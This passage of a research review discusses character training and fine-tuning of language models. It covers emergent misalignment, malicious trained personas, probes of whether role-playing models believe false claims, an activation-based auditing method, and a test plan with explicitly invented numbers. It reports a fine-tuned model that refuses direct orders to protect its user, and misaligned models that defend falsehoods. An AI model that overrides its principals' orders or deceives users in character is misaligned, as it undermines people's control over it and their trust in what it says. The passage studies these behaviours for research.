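Nadaf's injection experiment counts against the opposite extreme, that damage to the characters causes misalignment. It produced broad misalignment without changing any weights, so such damage isn't necessary. GPT-4o's quick recovery also suggests that much of the original repertoire survives, though Wang and colleagues tested only the default Assistant. Giving a model the questionnaire before misalignment, after it and after recovery would help separate the two effects. If the malicious answers disappeared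 but the other characters stayed crude and inconsistent, fine-tuning would have done lasting damage that a test of the Assistant alone would miss.

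## Characters trained on curated dialogue

In emergent misalignment, a malicious character appears as a side effect of training on something else. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also shape their assistants' characters on purpose, for example to make them curious and open-minded, but they have not published the full method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open version. Its researchers trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, into each of three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

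### From a constitution to a character

The method has three stages:

1. The team writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. The humorous character, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. In distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then favours the first kind of answer over the second.
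3. In introspection, the resulting model writes about itself and talks to a copy of itself, and the team fine-tunes it on these texts.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which in its standard form minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer in character, $y^-$ is the ordinary answer, *p* is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and $p_0$ is the probability the original model gives it. The loss falls as the answer in character becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to this change. The training examples leave out the constitution, so the model learns to answer in character without instructions.

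For the third stage, each model wrote 10,000 texts in response to ten prompts, asking for things like a biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model wrote such details with the constitution in its prompt, so they elaborate on a description that people had provided. This stage still looks a little like self-organisation, because no person wrote the details themselves.

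### Preferences and persistence

Language models' descriptions of their own personality are unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues measured preferences indirectly. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices, the team calculated Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In the usual version, the probability of choosing trait A over trait B is

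$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means that the model chooses A about 76% of the time.

The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the example answers for all three, which weakens this convergence as evidence, because the models may have learned the particular version of a loving assistant in those answers. Traits opposed to the constitution, such as arrogance, also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions concentrate on desired behaviour. The team takes this to mean that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall as others rose, but the fact that the opposed traits fell is informative.

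The team then tried to make the models drop their characters. They added one of eight instructions to each prompt, such as a request to stop role-playing, and used a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had written the answer. Models given a character only through a prompt often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering worked much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training gave the best average results.

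These results combine two effects: a new default style and worse instruction-following. Some of the instructions ask the model to answer as its real self, and a model whose default has become sarcastic can comply by being sarcastic. Others ask for a neutral style, so a model that stays sarcastic is failing to follow the instruction. Scoring the two kinds of instruction separately would show how much each effect contributes to the persistence.

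Another test avoids this problem by having the original model write the first answer in a conversation, after which the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.79 after distillation alone to 0.95 after the full training for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The introspective texts therefore helped the models stay in character after a reply written by the original model, but they also meant more training, and the team did not compare them with an equal amount of other dialogue in character.

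All of these results concern what the models wrote. Maiya and colleagues used activations only to build the steering method that they compared with their own. They describe the change in character as deep, but they measured depth by how well the behaviour persisted, and many different internal changes could produce that persistence. Similarly, the malicious Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67% to 54%, but its constitution encourages plausible but misleading answers, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model lost some knowledge or kept it and answered wrongly in character.

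*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned a whole model to show a persona in one subject, the persona's frequency in that subject often predicted its frequency in others. When they instead trained only three consecutive layers at a time, an unsafe persona spread less readily if those layers were later in the network. This suggests that the spread depends partly on changes made early in the computation, but it does not identify those changes.

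### Whether a model believes its character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B as the models played 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they collected false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They use "belief" to mean only a combination of probe scores and behaviour.

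The truth probe is a linear probe, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements to separate them by the activation at the last token. Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so the team rescaled them:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here *s* is a claim's raw score, and the other two terms are the average raw scores of ordinary false and true statements. On the normalised scale, ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the raw averages are −3 for false statements and 5 for true ones, a claim whose raw score rises from −3 to −2.6 moves up by 0.05 on the normalised scale. Because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false, the team trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

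Two further tests examined behaviour. In the first, the researchers wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the claim about the aether, such a question could be whether light can cross a perfect vacuum.

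For persona fine-tuning, the team used 300 questions with answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. It worked very well on the surface, since Llama gave its identity as the character in 98.4% of answers. They also applied Open Character Training to the same characters, and they trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
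|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 (relative to other false claims) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The outdated beliefs, which are plausible falsehoods, averaged 0.43 on the scale after persona fine-tuning. They must already have been at about 0.38 before it, so the training barely changed their position. When challenged, the model often withdrew these claims while still speaking as Darwin or Curie. It defended 65% of true claims that the character would have accepted, so it was not giving way to every challenge.

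The figure for Open Character Training is not directly comparable with the other two. It measures how much more probe scores rose for falsehoods accepted in the period than for falsehoods rejected at the time. Persona fine-tuning showed no gap on this measure. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the probe and scale. It was 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, 0.20 with a new probe, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. All three values are positive, which supports some real movement, but they vary too much to show whether it is small or large. On unscaled scores from the original probe, persona fine-tuning produced the larger gap, 0.93 against 0.56.

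### Why the misaligned models moved further

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning merely selects a role, such as Darwin, that the model already learned in pretraining, whereas training on bad advice would change associations that the model uses in every role. A simpler explanation is that the training data differ. Every example of bad medical advice teaches the model to give false information as the assistant. All 15 characters were instead given the same 300 questions, such as "Who are you?" and one about smells that bring back memories, which could hardly target Darwin's or Thucydides's particular mistakes. A system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, also named the character, so the model could treat the answers as belonging to that role. In the insecure-code experiments, a request that explained the bad code had a similar limiting effect.

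The choice of claims also widens the difference. The +0.28 figure averages two of the 13 categories tested on the misaligned models, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. These two moved most. Averaging the published figures for Llama over all 13 gives about +0.11, although some of those categories are neutral controls that were not expected to move. The same two categories also moved most in both of the other models tested, so the pattern is probably not chance. It is also striking that training on medical advice affected claims about the Holocaust at all. But some of the "false" statements, such as one calling Hitler a visionary leader, are partly value judgements, and a probe trained on plain facts may respond to something other than truth in them.

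To check whether the amount of training explained the difference, the team trained models on dialogue in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned models:

| Model | Examples | Ada Lovelace | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4,000 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,000 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7,049 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
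| Llama 3.3 70B | 7,049 | +0.17 | +0.44 |

Misalignment moved the scores further in three of the four comparisons. The difference in behaviour was clearer. The Lovelace models defended 2% to 10% of their claims, while the misaligned models defended 33% to 49%. However, this control covers only one character, and scores vary between comparisons. The misaligned Llama scores +0.44 here and +0.28 in the main comparison, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

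The misaligned models also defended false claims at high rates in every category, including claims about plain facts such as the capital of France. The defence test therefore partly measures general stubbornness in these models. However, they defended misaligned falsehoods more often than true statements (56% against 35% for Llama), which stubbornness alone would not explain.

As further support for their account, Sturgeon and colleagues report that Llama's truth direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original after misalignment and 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. But the first figure comes from layer 56 and the second from layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training, so character training rotated the direction more than misalignment did. This could be an early sign of reorganisation. It could also mean that several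 directions separate true from false about equally well, and that fitting a new probe produced a different one. Refitting the original model's probe on other statements would show how much the direction varies without any fine-tuning.

The study gives good evidence that a model can speak fluently as a character while its activations still represent the character's mistaken beliefs as mostly false. The evidence that misalignment and character training differ in kind is weaker, because Open Character Training changed behaviour about as much and the probe results depend on how one measures them.

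### The activation difference lens

Fine-tuning can also leave a mark on activations that has little to do with what the model is currently processing. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained these models for narrow purposes, such as teaching false facts about baking or producing emergent misalignment. The method, the activation difference lens, works as follows:

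1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the opening tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer.
3. Average the differences separately for each of the first five positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{orig}}_{i,j}\right)$$

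4. Insert the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and list the 20 tokens that become most likely.
5. Add a scaled copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

In this formula, *i* is the text, *j* is the position and *N* is the number of texts. The top tokens for one baking model included "Culinary" and the Korean word for art, even though the text was random. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles baking, the differences on random text should mostly have cancelled. Across model types, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training topic. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. With the average difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a cat-themed coffee.

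To test how much these results reveal, the team gave them to an auditing agent, a version of GPT-5 that had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the activation results. It reached at least the second-highest grade, which requires specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. With the activation results but no prompts, the agent still identified the general purpose of 82%.

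The team thinks the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always encoding "baking", whatever the text. They tested this in three small models by replacing the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three. Predictions on ordinary text improved in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the trace is unhelpful there. In Gemma they became slightly worse, but doing the same with other directions worsened them about as much. Those other directions were differences between two real activations, which are a stricter control than random directions.

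If overfitting is the cause, more varied data should reduce the trace. The team mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents of false facts. One web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Adding web text sometimes made the false facts harder to learn, especially in the small Llama model, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction. The team also found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, whose data cover many subjects.

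### A shift that resembles new structure

A constant trace shifts all concepts equally, so it leaves the distances between them unchanged. It would still pass several tests for new conceptual structure. It is missing from the original model, it appears on text about any subject, and it changes the output predictably when researchers add or remove it. A second fine-tuning run with another seed would probably reproduce it, because the topic of the data would be the same.

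In the toy model with four animals, fine-tuning can change the similarity scores without changing how the animals are arranged. Suppose that it adds (0, 0, 5) to every activation, so that dog becomes (3, 1, 9), puppy (7, 5, 9) and cat (1, 3, 9). The step from dog to puppy is still (4, 4, 0), but the cosine similarity of dog and puppy rises from 0.87 to 0.90, while that of dog and cat rises from 0.85 to 0.96. Dog is now more similar to cat than to puppy, so a researcher who compared these scores might wrongly report that fine-tuning had regrouped the animals by age. Subtracting each model's own average activation before the comparison removes the problem. Since the trace differs somewhat between positions, the average should come from the same position in the text as the activations being compared.

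A single projection also can't show whether a model's concepts have been reorganised. Su and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on an evil character's answers moved its activations further along an evil direction than fine-tuning it on incorrect advice did. Shifting every activation equally would give the same result without changing how the model's concepts relate to one another.

A constant shift can still matter. If a character is a position on an existing map of personas, as the work on the Assistant Axis suggests, character training might only need to move the model to that position. This would change the model in a real and lasting way without any new organisation. Nobody has shown that Open Character Training works this way, and none of the 33 models came from it. The method's training data fall somewhere between narrow documents and ordinary chat, since the answers share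 one voice but the prompts cover many subjects. Maiya and colleagues have released their models, so applying the lens to them would be straightforward.

### What the dialogues have not been shown to build

The strongest internal evidence from curated dialogue therefore concerns one property, truth, in two models. It shows that heavier character training can change how a probe scores some claims, but not whether the model groups people, values or events differently from before. Testing that requires comparing many concepts with one another in both the original and trained models. The behavioural tests of the 11 characters can't provide this comparison, however persistent the characters are.

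Probing for a character's traits may not help either. *OSPD* (2026), which introduces a method for training consistent characters, proposes a probe to predict whether a model received a full or a brief description of its character. It treats higher accuracy as a sign that the model has absorbed more of the character into its weights. Higher accuracy could instead be a sign that the model has absorbed less, because a model that had fully learned the character would need only the brief description. Its activations should then be nearly the same in both cases, making the probe less accurate.

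Much of what a character needs is probably in place before character training, because directions for traits such as evil form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared different ways of drawing out a trait, and the resulting directions all worked for steering but captured different facets of it. A direction that seems new after character training might therefore be another facet of an old persona. To count it as new, researchers would have to search the original model with several such methods and fail to find it.

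## How to test one model fine-tuned on dialogue

In 2026, an author writing as Oneshot Hotchoco posted a case study on Zenodo, a research repository that does not require peer review. The model studied was Qwen3.5-27B, an open chat model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 40 MB of natural Korean conversation accumulated over long use of GPT-4o. After training, the model's replies included structured descriptions of its own reasoning and traits. They also cited its relationship with the user in moral judgements, refused direct orders in order to protect the user, reframed emotions in advance and described responsibilities that came with its role.

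Hotchoco calls this pattern "Emergent Identity", a label for outputs that look stable and identity-like, and explicitly does not claim that the model is conscious, sentient or literally a person. Describing a pattern in the outputs is also not a claim about activations. But new organisation inside the model is one possible cause of such replies, and researchers could test for it.

### What the replies leave open

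According to the case study, neither the system prompt nor the training objective explicitly specified these behaviours. But supervised fine-tuning makes every token of the example replies more likely, so the objective implicitly includes any habit GPT-4o shows in those replies. If GPT-4o often described its reasoning or gently declined requests, a model trained on the transcripts should do the same. Two easy checks would be to search the 40 MB of training data for earlier instances of each behaviour and to put the same questions to the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B.

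A model can also pick up an identity from text that never mentions one. In *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a LessWrong forum post, researchers collected GPT-4o's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed those that named a model or company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the base model OLMo-3-32B identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of its replies to questions about its identity. This rose to 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers and to 45.5% after training on answers written by people. About 20 points of the 45-point increase therefore didn't require GPT-4o's answers. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the model before fine-tuning would not have shown this.

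The post's explanation is that pretraining text contains many samples of each well-known assistant's style, alongside its name. To test this, the researchers took three chat models that had begun calling themselves Claude after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and repeated the training with the answers rewritten in "caveman" English. The effect nearly disappeared in two of the three. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a larger relative of Hotchoco's model, claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. Yet its positions on sensitive Chinese political topics did not move towards Claude's, so tone alone can change how a model describes itself without changing its judgements. The researchers ran each setup only once, but the larger differences are hard to attribute to chance.

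### Which models to train

The first test should compare Hotchoco's model with the exact checkpoint it was fine-tuned from. That checkpoint, Qwen3.5-27B, was already a chat model, since its developer, Qwen, lists both pretraining and post-training. *Qwen3.5 Medium Models* (Marie, 2026) mentions a base version of only one of the three medium-sized models released that February, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This comparison would isolate the effect of the dialogues, but it would not show whether any inherited structure came from pretraining or from Qwen's own chat training.

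Both models should process the same texts, because their own replies would differ in wording. The texts can include replies from each model if both models process every reply, as in the study by Kassem and colleagues.

The next step is to repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial values of any added weights. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that seeds alone cause significant variation, both in overall scores and in the answers to individual test items. A striking reply might therefore appear in one run and not in the next. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, measured this variation by fine-tuning with three seeds and keeping everything else constant. Even if the seeds agree, the result could come from the Qwen weights that every run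 starts from, so the test also needs models trained on other text.

The **shuffled-dialogue control** keeps every message intact but follows it with a reply from a different conversation. The text still contains the same Korean words and GPT-4o's usual phrases, but no real exchanges. *DEAM* (2022), a paper on measuring dialogue coherence, describes both this kind of shuffling and a milder kind that only reorders turns within a conversation.

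The milder kind of shuffling, which moves whole question-and-answer pairs, may remove too little. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) scored 10,000 dialogues on how consistently the things they mention carry over from turn to turn. Moving whole pairs lowered the score only from 0.599 to 0.596, while separating questions from their answers lowered it to 0.547. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020) trained small dialogue models on conversations with their utterances in random order. Average probe accuracy was within 2 points of that for models trained on the original order, but accuracy on individual tasks sometimes changed more. One small transformer lost 9 points at classifying questions and gained 8 at identifying topics. Those models had at most about 70 million parameters, so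 a 27-billion-parameter model may well respond differently.

Shuffled dialogue can also teach a model habits that real dialogue would not. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) describes a model that distinguished shuffled text from the original with 97.8% accuracy, and suggests that the model had learned to recognise signs of shuffling more than coherence. A model trained on mismatched replies might learn to ignore the user. That habit would make it differ from Hotchoco's model even if the real dialogues had created nothing new.

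A matched corpus of coherent Korean conversations, with the same size, vocabulary and topics as the original dialogue, avoids this problem. Ideally, it would come in two versions. One would use conversations between GPT-4o and many unrelated users, which would keep GPT-4o's manner but contain no long relationship. The other would use conversations with replies written by people, which would remove GPT-4o's manner too. The secure code in Costa and Vicente's experiment served a similar purpose.

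The researchers could fine-tune models on the dialogues mixed with general text. Fine-tuning on narrow data can leave a constant bias in a model's activations, and mixing in unrelated text weakens it. Structure that depends on the dialogues' content should survive the mixing. The researchers would have to check that these models still show the reported behaviours. If they don't, any missing structure may mean only that the models learned less from the dialogues.

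Shuffling changes which words occur near each other across turns, so a difference between real and shuffled dialogues could still come from word co-occurrence. Fitting word vectors to each set would show how much of the difference co-occurrence predicts.

This is a lot of training, but it is feasible for a model of this size. *LONELY Phase 4* (2026), a self-published project, reports preregistered runs on Qwen3.6-27B, with three seeds, several training conditions and 36 sets of added weights in total. The deposit for *Athena* (2026), another claim about lasting identities in fine-tuned local models, includes the training data, logs and scripts, which would let other people build the controls. Someone who does not want to publish private conversations could still train the controls and release the measurements.

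### What to fix in advance

The researchers have 64 layers to choose from, so before looking at any fine-tuned model they should write down the concepts, layers and measures they will use and the smallest change they would count as reorganisation.

The case study suggests that if the model refuses orders so that it can protect the user, its representation of refusing might move away from rules and towards protecting and friendship. A test of this could use 40 concepts, including some unrelated ones, such as tools and months. Someone who has not read the dialogues would write several sentences for each concept without naming it. For example, "The nurse would not hand over the pills" could stand for refusing. Some sentences should cover topics that never come up in the dialogues, and some should be in English, to test whether the change extends beyond Korean.

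Crosscoders need a similar rule, because it is easy to pick the latent with the most appealing interpretation. Kassem and colleagues rank the latents by how specific their vectors are to one model and test only the top three. Researchers can set that number in the plan before training.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. A "surface trace" here means a change in tone, topic or word statistics that doesn't alter the relations among concepts.

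| Test | Measuring artefact | Surface trace | Reuse of old structure | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | They do nearly as well on random labels (low selectivity) | They do no better than a classifier given only the words | Probes fitted to the starting model still work | Only probes fitted to the fine-tuned models work |
| Similarity scores | Different pairs change in each seed | Changes vanish after subtracting each model's average, or shuffled dialogues cause them too | Concepts keep their relations, but the model uses them in new situations | The same pairs change in every seed, and by more than in the controls |
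| Crosscoder latents | Apparently new latents fail latent scaling | New latents respond to GPT-4o's stock phrases or to almost any text | Shared latents become active in new contexts | New latents recur across runs, and combinations of old ones cannot replace them |
| Interventions | They do no more than an unrelated direction | They change tone or topic everywhere | The same direction produces the same behaviour in the starting model | Changing one concept affects the newly linked one only in the fine-tuned models |
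| Unseen topics | Nothing consistent carries over | Tone carries over but judgements do not | A prompt can get the same judgements from the starting model | Judgements change in ways that prompts cannot reproduce |

No row is decisive by itself. For example, a probe fitted to the starting model could fail on the fine-tuned model just because fine-tuning rotated an arrangement that was already there. Similarity scores help here because rotations don't change them.

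### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the researchers train five models on the real dialogues and five on shuffled ones, with a new seed for each model and a new shuffle for each control. They chose layer 32 in advance. For every model, they average the activations for each concept, subtract the model's overall average and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of concepts. With 40 concepts, the resulting similarity matrix has 780 distinct pairs. These are invented values for six of them:

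| Pair | Starting model | Dialogues, seed 1 | Dialogues, seed 2 | Shuffled, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusing–rules | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| refusing–protecting | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| refusing–friendship | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| rules–protecting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| rules–friendship | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| protecting–friendship | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

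The researchers measure agreement across seeds by subtracting the starting model's column from each of the others and correlating the changes. The two dialogue models changed in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.95. Their correlations with the shuffled model are 0.32 and 0.53, so the shuffled text, which contains the same words, reproduces part of the pattern. Correlating the raw similarities would be misleading because all the models share what they inherited from the starting model. Six pairs are far too few for a reliable correlation, and a real study would use all 780.

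The prediction about refusing can be reduced to one number for each model:

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{refusing, protecting}} + s_{\text{refusing, friendship}}\right) - s_{\text{refusing, rules}}$$

where *s* is a similarity from the table. *G* is −0.45 in the starting model and 0.00 in the first dialogue model, a gain of 0.45. Suppose that the ten models have these gains:

| Training text | Gain in *G* for each of five seeds | Average |
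|---|---|---|
| Real dialogues | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled dialogues | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difference between the averages is 0.23. If shuffling the dialogues made no difference, any five of the ten models could equally well have been the "real" group. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five models from ten give a difference of at least 0.23, namely the actual grouping and the one that swaps the models with gains of 0.15 and 0.20. The permutation p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008.

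This calculation treats each training run as one observation. A researcher could get a far smaller p-value by treating 10,000 test sentences as 10,000 observations, but that would only show that two particular models differ. Two models trained on the same text with different seeds would probably also differ significantly on such a test. With three models in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six models, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

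Because the plan named layer 32, its p-value needs no correction for the other 63 layers. A search through all 64 layers would need a correction such as Bonferroni, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and here gives 64 × 0.008, or 0.51. With five models in each group, even a perfect separation would give 64/252, or 0.25, after this correction, so a significant result would require at least seven models in each group.

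A better method uses the same idea as permutation calibration. For each of the 252 groupings, the researchers compute the difference at every layer and keep the largest. Suppose the largest difference in the actual grouping is 0.31, at layer 41, and nine of the 252 groupings, including the actual one, have a difference of at least 0.31 at some layer. The corrected p-value is then 9/252, or 0.036. This method corrects for searching across layers and, unlike Bonferroni, accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

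The same analysis must then be repeated with the matched corpora. If models trained on GPT-4o's conversations with unrelated users also gained 0.30, the long relationship in Hotchoco's data would explain almost none of the regrouping, even if the real dialogues produced a clearly larger gain than the shuffled ones. Because the claim requires both comparisons to succeed, testing both needs no further correction for multiple comparisons.

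### How to read the result

Support for new organisation would require a larger gain from the real dialogues than from every control. The gain should appear in the same pairs of concepts across seeds, persist when general text is mixed in, and not be predictable from word counts in the dialogues. The new relation should also affect the model's behaviour. Strengthening the direction for protecting should make the fine-tuned models refuse more harmful orders on unseen topics. An equal push along an unrelated direction should not do this, and the same push along the protecting direction should have much less effect in the starting model. Finally, the starting model should not show the same arrangement when a prompt tells it to act as a protective friend. This may be the hardest test to pass, since chat models can already play many characters.

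Some results would count clearly against the claim. If the starting model showed the same arrangement when prompted, the dialogues would only have made an existing character the default. If the shuffled dialogues produced the same gain, the gain would not depend on the exchange between user and assistant. If the regrouping appeared in Hotchoco's original model but in none of the new runs on the same data, it would be a quirk of one training run, not a stable effect of the dialogues.

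A null result is weaker evidence than any of these. Given the spread of gains in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate. An observed difference of 0.02 would therefore be compatible with a true difference anywhere from −0.12 to 0.16. If the plan had set 0.20 as the smallest change that matters, this would be reasonable evidence against a reorganisation of that size at layer 32. With a threshold of 0.05, the researchers would need more runs before concluding anything.

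Even a precise null result applies only to the listed concepts and the chosen measure. Fine-tuning on the dialogues might have changed relations among concepts that weren't listed, or changed relations in ways that cosine similarity cannot detect. If the result is null, imitation of GPT-4o or a character that Qwen3.5-27B could already play might be enough to explain the replies that Hotchoco reported.
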